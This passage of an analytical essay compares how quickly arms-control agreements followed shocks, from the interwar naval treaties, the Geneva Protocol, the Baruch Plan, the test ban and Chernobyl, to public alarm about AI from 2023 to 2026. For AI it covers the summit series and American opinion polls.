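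Baldwin suggested a compromise in which the air force would expand first and the other two services more slowly. The army accepted a 50 percent cut. The Admiralty withdrew its shipbuilding plans, expecting Japan's conduct at the coming naval talks to justify them, and then also gave up the £13 million Chamberlain had offered. Hall finds this hard to understand, since the navy could have spent the money on its base at Singapore and on oil for the voyage there.

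In March 1935 the government announced a change of policy in a White Paper, an official policy statement. It said that Britain could no longer safely postpone more spending on arms and named German rearmament as one reason. Cecil complained in *The Peace Ballot* that the White Paper returned to the old scepticism about the League, and he was pleased that so many people had disapproved. Before the general election that November, Baldwin asked for support to repair gaps in Britain's defences but promised "no great armaments". He won a large majority. In March 1936 a second White Paper announced two new battleships, an increase in cruisers to seventy and a larger air force.

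The table shows what Britain spent on the three armed services, in round numbers, for financial years starting in April. The last two totals vary somewhat with how one counts borrowing and related civil spending.

| Financial year | Spending | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1932–33 | £103 million | – |
| 1933–34 | £108 million | 5% |
| 1934–35 | £114 million | 6% |
| 1935–36 | £137 million | 20% |
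| 1936–37 | £186 million | 36% |
| 1937–38 | About £260 million | About 40% |
| 1938–39 | £380–400 million | About 50% |

Spending barely rose for two years after the Cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule, then rose faster every year. The first large increase came in the financial year that began while volunteers were still collecting Peace Ballot forms. In early 1937 the government said it might spend £1,500 million over five years and would borrow up to £400 million of it, so it no longer had to pay for rearmament from taxes alone.

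### Japan's withdrawal

The Japanese navy had been moving against the treaties since 1930. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to win approval for the London treaty, and a gunman shot him soon afterwards. By 1933 Admiral Katō Kanji's fleet faction, which opposed the limits, had forced many of the treaty's supporters out of the service. New staff rules stopped the Cabinet from overruling the navy on the size of the fleet.

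At the end of 1933 Japan was only 600 tons below its ceiling under the London limits, while the United States was 157,280 tons below its own. In March 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt signed an act authorising 102 more ships by 1942, though Congress still had to provide the money. If both navies stayed within the treaty, the Americans would catch up with Japan and then move well ahead.

That summer, according to Hall, senior Japanese officers petitioned their leaders to end the Washington treaty. The naval staff sent Captain Shimomura Shōsuke to Washington and London, and he warned the Americans that no delegate who accepted the existing ratio could live in Japan again. The government settled its policy in August and early September, and ministers submitted the decision to the emperor on 7 September. Japan would give notice before the end of the year and demand the right to a fleet as large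 as any other.

Britain still tried to prevent a break. In talks that began in London in October, Japan proposed a *common upper limit*, a single maximum for every navy. The British offered to recognise Japan's equal status if it voluntarily declared a building programme close to the old ratio. When Ambassador Matsudaira turned this down in November, British ministers prepared a further concession. Japan could narrow the gap with Britain gradually, then close it much faster after 1942. By then, Britain hoped to be safer in Europe. The ministers did not tell the Americans, who opposed any increase in Japan's share.

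These offers came too late, because Japan had made its decision two months earlier. When Saito delivered the notice on 29 December, he explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and abolish or severely limit "aggressive war vessels". He wrote that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but that none would. He also promised that Japan did not intend to expand its navy.

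A full conference met in London in December 1935. Admiral Nagano Osami again presented the common upper limit. Davis, the chief American delegate, said it would change the ratio from 5:5:3 to 5:5:5 or 3:3:3. The American delegation told the conference that the discussion had only strengthened American opposition, according to a State Department telegram. Japan withdrew on 15 January 1936, after every other delegation had objected to the plan. The remaining powers agreed to meet again the next day, according to Papers Past's *Impasse Reached*.

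### The second London treaty

Italy dropped out next. The League had imposed economic sanctions on it for invading Abyssinia, now Ethiopia. In late February the Italian ambassador said that Mussolini could not sign a naval treaty while the sanctions lasted, although Italy had no objection to the limits themselves. France wavered too, until it learned that Britain and the United States might sign with Germany instead. Only the United States, France and most of the British Empire signed on 25 March 1936.

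With no limits on numbers, the treaty's main restrictions, in the text from His Majesty's Stationery Office, were these:

- Battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted it by April 1937.
- New cruisers could not exceed 8,000 tons, and nobody would start any with guns larger than 6.1 inches before 1943. A power that felt threatened by another country's cruisers could go back to building ships of 10,000 tons.
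- Each power would announce its building programme every year and send details of a ship at least four months before laying its keel.

Another clause allowed a country at war to suspend any of its obligations. Signatories could also exceed the limits if an outside power did so, or depart from them if their national security required it. Japan never agreed to the smaller gun, so the limit on battleship guns went back to 16 inches. Hall calls the loopholes "big enough to steam a battleship through" and concludes that the agreement had no effect on what its members built.

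The information rules might have been useful if everyone had joined, but Japan refused and so could keep its designs secret. Britain persuaded Germany and the Soviet Union to sign similar agreements in July 1937, but had to allow the Soviet Union larger guns and exempt its Pacific fleet. The 1936 treaty took effect that month, almost seven months after Britain had begun building its two new battleships.

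A separate deal with Germany raises a similar doubt about how much any of this counts as restraint. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build up to 35 per cent of British naval strength, which raised Germany's limit from the 108,000 tons set by the Versailles treaty to about 400,000. Germany was promising to stop at a size it could not reach for years, and Britain was giving up a stricter limit that Hitler was already breaking. Hall suggests that Britain may still have benefited by accident, because knowing Germany's target discouraged it from building battleships with money it later needed for aircraft.

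### Fading memory or a changed threat

Fading memory of the war is a poor explanation for the end of the naval limits. British volunteers were still collecting Peace Ballot forms when Japan gave notice, and their government was still looking for a compromise. American voters had not forgotten the war either. Congress passed the first of several neutrality acts in August 1935, largely to keep the United States from being drawn into another European war, as it had been in 1917.

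Japan, the country that left, had less of this kind of memory to lose. It had joined the winning side in 1914, taken German territory in China and the Pacific, and avoided the mass casualties of the European armies. Its leaders accepted limits in 1922 mainly because they could not afford a race with the United States. By the mid-1930s they saw both the cost and the danger differently. Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, notes that politicians in the 1920s had expected cuts in arms spending to bring prosperity, whereas in the 1930s government spending, even on warships, seemed to help economies recover. If the cost of the race had kept the window open in 1921, this change in economic thinking mattered a good deal.

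Historians disagree about how American policy looked from Tokyo. Maurer and Maurer (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* that the Depression turned Americans inward and that Japanese naval leaders stopped believing the United States would use its wealth to build a larger fleet. Hall instead emphasises Japanese fears that American shipyards had started building up to the treaty limits and would soon leave Japan behind. Japanese officers may have believed both, since an act that authorised 102 ships without paying for them could look like both a future threat and a present weakness. If Maurer and Maurer are right, American reluctance to get involved in another war helped to end restraint by making it look less risky to leave the treaty.

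The change in Tokyo also had domestic causes. Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio since Japan accepted it, and Hall thinks the treaties discredited the liberal politicians who signed them. This fits Downs's account of costs, except that the losers in Japan were naval officers, who gained enough power to decide the policy themselves. Popular feeling in Japan was also strong, but it favoured a bigger fleet, so more public attention would probably have made an agreement harder.

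The Americans also share some responsibility, since they would not discuss a higher Japanese ratio even when Britain was ready to. Discussing one probably would not have saved the treaty, because Japan wanted formal equality and Matsudaira had already rejected any binding obligation to keep a smaller navy. The United States insisted on superiority, so the two governments had very little to negotiate about.

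The attention argument is more convincing if it is limited to naval ratios, since people can care about war without caring about those. By 1936 few Americans seem to have followed the subject. The Los Angeles Times responded to the Japanese walkout with "So now for a naval race!", and the Senate approved the second London treaty after two hours of half-hearted debate. Roosevelt and Baldwin staked less of their prestige on the conference than their predecessors had in 1930. This indifference helps to explain why nobody fought harder for a better treaty, but it came more than a year after Japan's decision and so can't have caused it.

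The window for limiting the three largest navies closed between April 1930, when Japan signed the London treaty, and September 1934, when it decided to leave. Japan's occupation of Manchuria and its navy's growing control over policy explain the timing better than any change in British or American attitudes to war.

### What delayed British rearmament

Anti-war feeling could not keep Japan in the treaty, but it may have slowed Britain's reaction. In November 1936, Baldwin told the House of Commons that if he had called for rearmament in 1933 or 1934, Britain's "pacific democracy" would not have supported him and he would have lost the next election. He cited the East Fulham by-election as evidence. Churchill, by then the best-known critic of the government's defence policy, later accused him of putting his party before his country.

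The records of the 1934 debate show that ministers worried more about money than about voters. Chamberlain mainly argued that Britain could not pay for defence against Germany and Japan at once, and he got most of what he wanted. Public opinion came up mainly when ministers were deciding which service to favour. Samuel Hoare, the minister for India, thought it would be easier to "sell" aircraft than ships, and Baldwin pointed out that Parliament and the public were most worried about German bombers.

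The Treasury was not necessarily wrong to resist. The historian George Peden, in a study of its role in rearmament, argues that its spending limits forced the services to choose priorities, and that shortages of skilled workers and factories would have slowed them anyway. The naval industry had shrunk badly during the 1920s, when Vickers-Armstrong became almost the only supplier of heavy guns and armour. Extra money in 1934 could have started to rebuild that capacity sooner, but would not have produced many ships immediately.

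Strategy also caused some of the delay. Ministers could not decide what navy Britain needed while they disagreed about whether Japan was an enemy, and Chamberlain spent much of 1934 seeking a non-aggression pact with Japan that would make the larger fleet unnecessary. The Admiralty added to its own problems by refusing the money he offered.

Hall notes that before every naval conference the Treasury could argue against building ships that the next treaty might abolish. Naval Gazing argues that the treaty limits also protected the navy, because admirals could cite an official target when they asked for money, which the army and air force could not do. The treaties barred Britain from starting new battleships until 1937, so neither voters nor the Treasury can explain why it began none earlier in the decade.

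The evidence that public opinion was the main cause is therefore weaker than Baldwin suggested. Within five months of the ballot result, his government won an election on a promise of limited rearmament, and spending then rose quickly without any sign that people had become less afraid of war. Opinion probably had more influence on what ministers admitted in public and which forces they funded. Between 1932 and 1938, spending on the air force rose roughly eightfold, while spending on the army rose a little over threefold. Army planners had to contend with a widespread determination never to send another mass army to fight in France.

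## How soon agreements followed other shocks

The naval treaties support four different answers to the question of how long restraint lasted after the First World War.

| Counting from the Armistice to | Interval | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|
| The first treaty (Washington, February 1922) | 3 years 3 months | How long the powers took to agree |
| The last new costly limit (London, April 1930) | 11 years 5 months | The latest date on which three of them were still willing |
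| Notice of withdrawal (Japan, December 1934) | 16 years 2 months | How long all five stayed formally committed |
| Expiry (December 1936) | 18 years 2 months | How long the limits were binding |

The longest interval is more than five times the shortest. Only the first, from the shock to an agreement, can be clearly measured for most other shocks, because historians can usually date an agreement but can rarely date when governments stopped being willing to make one. This interval is also the least informative about how long a window lasts, since governments may stay willing for years after they sign.

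### Poison gas

The First World War also led to limits on poison gas. In the Versailles treaty of 1919, the Allies reaffirmed a prewar ban on using gas and forbade Germany to make or import it, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War*. At the Washington conference, the powers put a similar ban into a separate treaty that also restricted submarines. The U.S. Senate approved that treaty without a dissenting vote, but it never took effect because it needed France's ratification and France objected to the submarine rules.

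Governments took up gas warfare again in 1925, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade. The United States wanted to ban the export of gas for use in war, France suggested a protocol against using it, and Poland proposed adding bacteriological weapons. Delegates signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, six years and seven months after the Armistice. The dispute over submarines caused at least three years of that delay, since the powers had already agreed on gas in 1922.

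The protocol required little sacrifice. NTI, an organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, notes that it let countries keep developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons and had no system of verification. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first.

Some governments took decades to ratify even this protocol. A US Senate committee endorsed it in 1926, but the full Senate did not vote on it after strong lobbying against it, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. Japan ratified it in 1970. Italy ratified it in 1928 but later used gas in Ethiopia. Armies mostly observed the ban in the Second World War, although fear of retaliation may explain that as well as the protocol does. Treaties banning the weapons themselves came in 1972 for biological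 weapons and 1993 for chemical ones, more than fifty and more than seventy years after the Armistice.

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was a sudden shock, and it led to a very ambitious proposal within a year. The first step, a United Nations commission to study the control of atomic energy, took less than six months and required no country to give anything up. Stalin agreed to the commission in December, and the General Assembly approved it on 24 January 1946.

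On 14 June the American representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the commission with a plan to hand atomic energy over to an international body, which would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Baruch also insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan went no further.

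*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center essay on documents from Stalin's files, shows that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection after a scientific adviser warned Moscow in October 1946 that it seemed to oppose verification of any kind. According to the essay, it is doubtful that Soviet leaders thought an agreement possible or even desirable, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union on the commission, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

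American support was also weak. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that by mid-1946, about when Baruch presented the plan, the US administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control. They describe support for such radical schemes as "tenuous and fleeting" and think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail.

The Baruch Plan failed within seventeen months of Hiroshima, too soon for fading attention to be a good explanation. The bomb frightened people in both the United States and the Soviet Union, but it also led the Soviet government to speed up its own bomb project. If a restraint window requires all the necessary rivals to be willing, this one may never have opened. In 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan all had battleships to trade, but in 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet foreign minister,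 Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device to keep it that way. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a similar argument that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They signed two agreements the following summer.

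The first agreement set up the *hotline*, a direct communications link between the two governments, on 20 June 1963. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* shows that the idea predated the crisis. The United States proposed rapid communication between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union did so in July, but both proposals were part of drafts for general disarmament, and the Soviet version could not be separated from the rest. In December, two months after the crisis, an American paper suggested adopting such measures individually. The crisis therefore seems to have helped by separating a small measure from disarmament proposals that were making no progress. The agreement required each government to maintain its end of a telegraph line with a radio backup, and it did not limit any weapons.

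The second was the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It came nine months after the crisis. The final negotiations took only twelve days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But the alarm about testing had started almost nine and a half years before the treaty, when fallout from Castle Bravo, an American test in early 1954, contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Talks on a ban began the next year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

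*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a complete ban. They disagreed mainly about inspections, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake and the Soviet government did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed on a partial ban except for the number of inspections and the length of a pause in small underground tests. Then, on 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of settling both points at that month's summit disappeared. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin.

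The United States had also suggested leaving underground tests out of the treaty, which would make inspections unnecessary. On 27 August 1962, two months before the Cuban crisis, it and Britain presented a full draft of such a treaty. The next day the American delegate, Arthur Dean, told negotiators that it would not take long to conclude, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962). Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963.

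Burr and Montford think the crisis made both sides more eager to reach agreement, but they also emphasise that China was close to having a bomb. President Kennedy hoped a test ban would pressure China to stop, while the American negotiator believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China. A conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963 also helped. The crisis probably hastened a treaty that was already drafted, but it is hard to say by how much.

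The treaty had drawbacks for its signatories. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that the country needed to test "in all environments" to stay ahead, and they accepted the treaty only on conditions that included further testing. Underground tests were also more expensive. But soon after the treaty, testing was about as frequent as it had been before the pause. The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* give a worldwide average of 57 tests for 1955 to 1958, the last four years before the pause. There were 178 in 1962, when both superpowers were rushing to test again, and 60 in 1964. More than two-thirds of all nuclear tests took place after 1963. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature only in 1996 and is still not in force.

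### Chernobyl

The fastest agreements came after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union had failed to tell its neighbours promptly. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to have international agreements drafted. Experts from 62 countries drafted two between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the accident.

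One convention requires countries to report an accident that might release dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border. It took effect on 27 October, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The other sets out how countries can help each other after an accident, and took effect the following February. Each government decides whether it can help and on what terms, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

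The drafters could work quickly partly because the IAEA had already written voluntary guidelines on both subjects. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, notes that after Chernobyl most members wanted to make the guidelines binding, and that neither convention deals with the safe operation of reactors or the prevention of accidents. Hungary's delegate said at the time that the conventions were "merely the first step along the road", according to a record published by the IAEA.

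### Cost and preparation

The next table puts these agreements in order of speed, with the Washington treaty for comparison.

| Shock | Agreement | Time from shock, to the nearest month | What signatories gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Two accident conventions | 5 months | Freedom to keep some accidents secret |
| Hiroshima | UN commission to study control | 6 months | Nothing |
| Cuban missile crisis | Hotline | 8 months | The cost of a cable and a radio link |
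| Cuban missile crisis | Limited test ban | 9 months, or 9 years 5 months from Castle Bravo | Tests above ground, in space and under water |
| First World War | Washington treaty | 3 years 3 months | Battleships in service and under construction |
| First World War | Geneva Protocol | 6 years 7 months | First use of gas and germ weapons |
| Hiroshima | Baruch Plan | Failed within 17 months | National control of atomic energy |

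The three quickest agreements, all within eight months, dealt with reporting, communication or study, and required governments to give up very little. Of the two that would have taken important weapons away from their owners, one took more than three years and the other failed. This is roughly what Downs's account of costs would predict. Because the definition of a restraint window requires a sacrifice, the hotline and the UN commission don't count, and the Chernobyl conventions barely do.

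Even agreements that required little of their signatories did not always come quickly. The Geneva Protocol came more than six years after the Armistice, and the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which required even less, came almost ten years after it.

Preparation may matter as much as how much states must give up. The Chernobyl conventions grew out of existing guidelines, both superpowers had proposed a hotline before they needed one, and the test ban had a complete draft. Kingdon's model predicts this. But small measures are also easier to draft in quiet times, so agreements that require little sacrifice tend to be better prepared, and a handful of cases cannot separate the two factors. The test ban is the most useful case because it required a real sacrifice and still followed the crisis quickly once both sides accepted a draft that avoided the dispute over inspections. The Washington treaty is weaker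 evidence that preparation matters, since Hughes's plan came late.

Hindsight can also distort judgments of how much a country gave up in an agreement. The test ban now looks like a fairly small sacrifice because underground testing turned out to be an adequate substitute, but in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs did not expect it to be.

### Focusing events

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to study why some disasters change policy while others, just as destructive, do not. He uses the term *focusing event* for a sudden calamity that makes citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions.

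Lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare describe Birkland's "political model", in which the attention a disaster attracts depends on its damage, deaths and scope, the amount of news coverage, how many people mobilise to discuss it, and what they think of existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. Birkland says this is because there is more politics in earthquakes.

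Specialists may be one source of those politics. Birkland writes in *Lessons of Disaster* that experts know about the earthquake threat in places outside California, such as Memphis, where the public is much less aware of it. Many engineers and social scientists also want more *mitigation*, which is work done in advance to reduce a disaster's harm. After an earthquake, they can argue for changes they already wanted.

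This fits Chernobyl, where the IAEA had specialists and guidelines, but Hiroshima shows how much it leaves out. The destruction was enormous, news of it spread worldwide, and by the end of 1945 scientists had formed several groups to campaign for international control. By Birkland's list of causes, Hiroshima should have been an extremely strong focusing event, and control of the bomb did go straight to the top of the diplomatic agenda. But Birkland's model was designed to explain attention within a country, not whether a rival government will accept a particular bargain.

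### What the comparison leaves out

The seven rows in the table come from only four shocks, each with its own complications. The First World War accounts for two rows and the atomic bomb for two more. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is in effect a single observation, because one large disturbance to decisions at the time could have changed the result. They recommend studying how people reasoned during the episode and relying less on how it ended.

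The cases are also famous, mostly because they led to something. Hatz found 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and several study the same few years around 1945. A shock that briefly alarmed diplomats and led to nothing is much less likely to have been studied. Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of such shocks.

This omission can distort the intervals badly. Suppose four of ten similar shocks lead to agreements, after 5, 8, 9 and 39 months, and the other six lead to none within ten years. A historian who studies only the agreements will find a median delay of 8.5 months. The median for all ten shocks is more than ten years, because over half of them still have no agreement by then. This bias is general, and it makes political windows seem more likely to produce agreements than they are.

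Contrary to the theory, some shocks make agreement harder. The U-2 incident made nuclear danger more prominent but wrecked a test ban that was nearly ready. The Berlin crisis of 1961 helped end the pause in testing. If the Cuban crisis counts as evidence that alarm leads to agreements, these two should probably count as evidence against it, since they involved the same governments, the same negotiations and a similar fear of war.

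Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. This suggests that governments often choose terms that demand little of them. But the collection includes only agreements, so it can't show how often shocks failed to produce one.

Their data suggest that unusually demanding agreements do not come only from disasters. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, and the following decade produced none. Wan and colleagues attribute such agreements to mutual trust combined with mutual vulnerability, which lasted from the late Cold War until the optimism that followed the Soviet collapse ended. Rivals made these commitments when their relations were improving, which is hard to explain as a response to fresh alarm.

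## Public alarm about AI since 2023 and how long it has lasted

Alarm about AI has risen sharply twice since 2023. Governments responded to the first alarm with a series of summits, which within two years focused mostly on investment and use. The second began in September 2026, so nobody can know yet how long it will last. Researchers can use opinion polls, which historians of the 1920s lack, to check whether belief and attention rose and fell together.

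### From Bletchley to New Delhi

On 22 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter. It called for a pause of at least six months in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The shock came from a striking new product and warnings from some of the people building such products, not from a disaster.

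Britain then invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park, and three other countries hosted the meetings that followed.

| Summit | Date | Months since the first letter | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | 7 | Risks from the most capable models |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | 14 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
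| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | 23 | Access, innovation, jobs and sustainability |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | 35 | Wider use and economic benefits |

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed. The governments promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but they accepted no limits.

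At Seoul, governments described innovation and inclusivity as goals that belonged with safety. But companies made the most demanding promise of the summit series there. Sixteen AI developers voluntarily agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No government undertook to enforce the promise.

The Paris statement listed six priorities, one of which mentioned safety, with "safe" among seven adjectives for the kind of AI the signatories wanted. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of AI investment in France, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the text dealt too little with national security, so its refusal was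 not simple indifference to risk. A year later, the organisers in New Delhi divided the work into seven themes, including "safe and trusted AI", skills, science and economic development.

Safety therefore lost its central place about 15 months after the Bletchley summit, or 23 months after the first letter. Neither period measures how long a window for restraint stayed open, because the governments never accepted a limit that required them to give anything up.

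It is also unclear whether fading alarm caused the change. Each host had a strong influence on the agenda, and France wanted investment while India wanted poorer countries to have access to the technology. President Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit and cancelled his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day. The month he took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, which made American politicians more worried about losing their lead. Four summits with four hosts are too few to separate these causes.

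The public does not seem to have calmed down since 2023. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In August 2023, 52 per cent said that it did. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that the share was again 52 per cent in June 2026, while only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The large change came before August 2023. In 2021 the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one, compared with more than five to one in 2026.

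Some of the institutions governments created in 2023 also survived, as Downs would have expected. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, but it kept its staff and went on testing.

### The resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His post on X announcing his resignation from Anthropic drew 159 million views within days, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) dates the post to 8 September, while Newton's column implies 7 September. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic then said there was a more than one in ten chance that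 AI would kill everyone within ten years, and newspapers and broadcasters in several countries reported the estimate. A week after the resignation, TIME published a cover story on the industry's growing alarm, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026).

Researchers had left AI companies over safety before, with little effect outside the field. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that earlier warnings didn't spread because conditions weren't right, and that events earlier in 2026 changed those conditions. These included a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Newton notes that OpenAI had also published several worried posts over the preceding weekend.

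If Lambert is right, the shock was a series of events over some months, which the public noticed when the resignation happened. That would resemble 1921, when fear of a naval race had been growing for some time before Congress acted on it. The starting date would also be somewhat arbitrary, although 8 September is easy to defend as the start of mass attention.

### What Americans believed

Pollsters questioned Americans within two weeks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans, and that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll conducted with The Economist from 18 to 21 September, in which 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans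 called the risks of AI very serious.

Two larger releases followed: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and one from the AP-NORC polling centre, which Labow (2026) described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The table lists them alongside earlier and later surveys.

| Survey | Dates | Adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
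| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% more harm |
| Pew | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited | 52% more concerned |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% more harm |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
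| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 | Speed of AI development in the United States | 64% too quick |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

The 73 per cent figure attracted the most notice, but the two questions are too different to show a twenty-point rise from the 53 per cent of a year before. A person can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely, as most people are about house fires. The polling methods also differed. Quinnipiac telephoned randomly generated numbers, while YouGov questions people who have signed up to its online panel, a method that Roser distrusts enough to leave out of his comparison.

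Quinnipiac's question on harm and good is the only one in the table that the same pollster asked both before and after the resignation. The share expecting more harm went from 55 to 53 per cent. Chance could produce a difference of about four points with samples of this size, so a small rise in pessimism is possible but a large one is very unlikely. However, the question was about people's daily lives, and somebody newly frightened of extinction might have given the same answer as in March. YouGov, by contrast, reported that concerns were "rising quickly".

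SmarterArticles says more generally that the September warnings were not news to most people. In the 2025 survey, 63 per cent already thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Roser's comparison can't show how much opinion changed after the warnings, because four of its five main surveys ended before September. It does show that Americans were more negative than positive about AI across five differently worded questions, and that most of them had reached this view before Coxon resigned.

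The public agreed more on what to do than one might expect in an election year. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Asked to choose among several options for the pace of development, 47 per cent chose slowing down and another 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. But 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A treaty on superintelligence would mainly address the second fear.

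### How much the subject occupied them

Measuring salience requires a different kind of question. Every month Gallup asks, without offering a list, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup's wording, from July 2026). Peters and Hogwood used earlier answers to this question to test Downs's issue-attention cycle. It is the best repeated measure for this period, but it is imprecise because Gallup has no separate category for AI. The closest category is the advancement of computers and technology. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, less than 0.5 per cent of respondents gave an answer in this category in May, June and July 2026, and 1 per cent did in August and September.

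The small rise came before the resignation, and September's figure was no higher than August's. But Gallup started its September survey on the first of the month, so some people probably answered before Coxon resigned. Gallup also rounds to whole numbers, so the share could have doubled and still been reported as 1 per cent. And someone who worries about AI mostly because of jobs might answer "unemployment" instead of AI.

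People rank AI much higher when a pollster suggests it. When AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October which issues were among the most important to their vote in the congressional elections, 35 per cent included AI, compared with 85 per cent for the economy, 69 per cent for health care and 64 per cent for the war with Iran (EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found the same three subjects at the top of Gallup's list. By early October the share of Americans who considered inflation the most important issue had reached a new high, and inflation had been the top issue for four years (YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*, 2026).

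The gap between 1 and 35 per cent resembles the one between open and direct questions in the pollution polls of the 1970s. For AI, the gap seems to have existed near the height of the alarm, though the two figures come from different months. Attention to AI may have been widespread but shallow, with many people reading about extinction but then basing their votes on prices.

Nobody seems to have published a weekly count of news stories or web searches about AI risk covering September to December 2026. The 159 million views and the magazine cover show that attention peaked, but not how fast it fell afterwards, so any figure for how long this alarm lasted is a guess.

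### What the American and Chinese governments did

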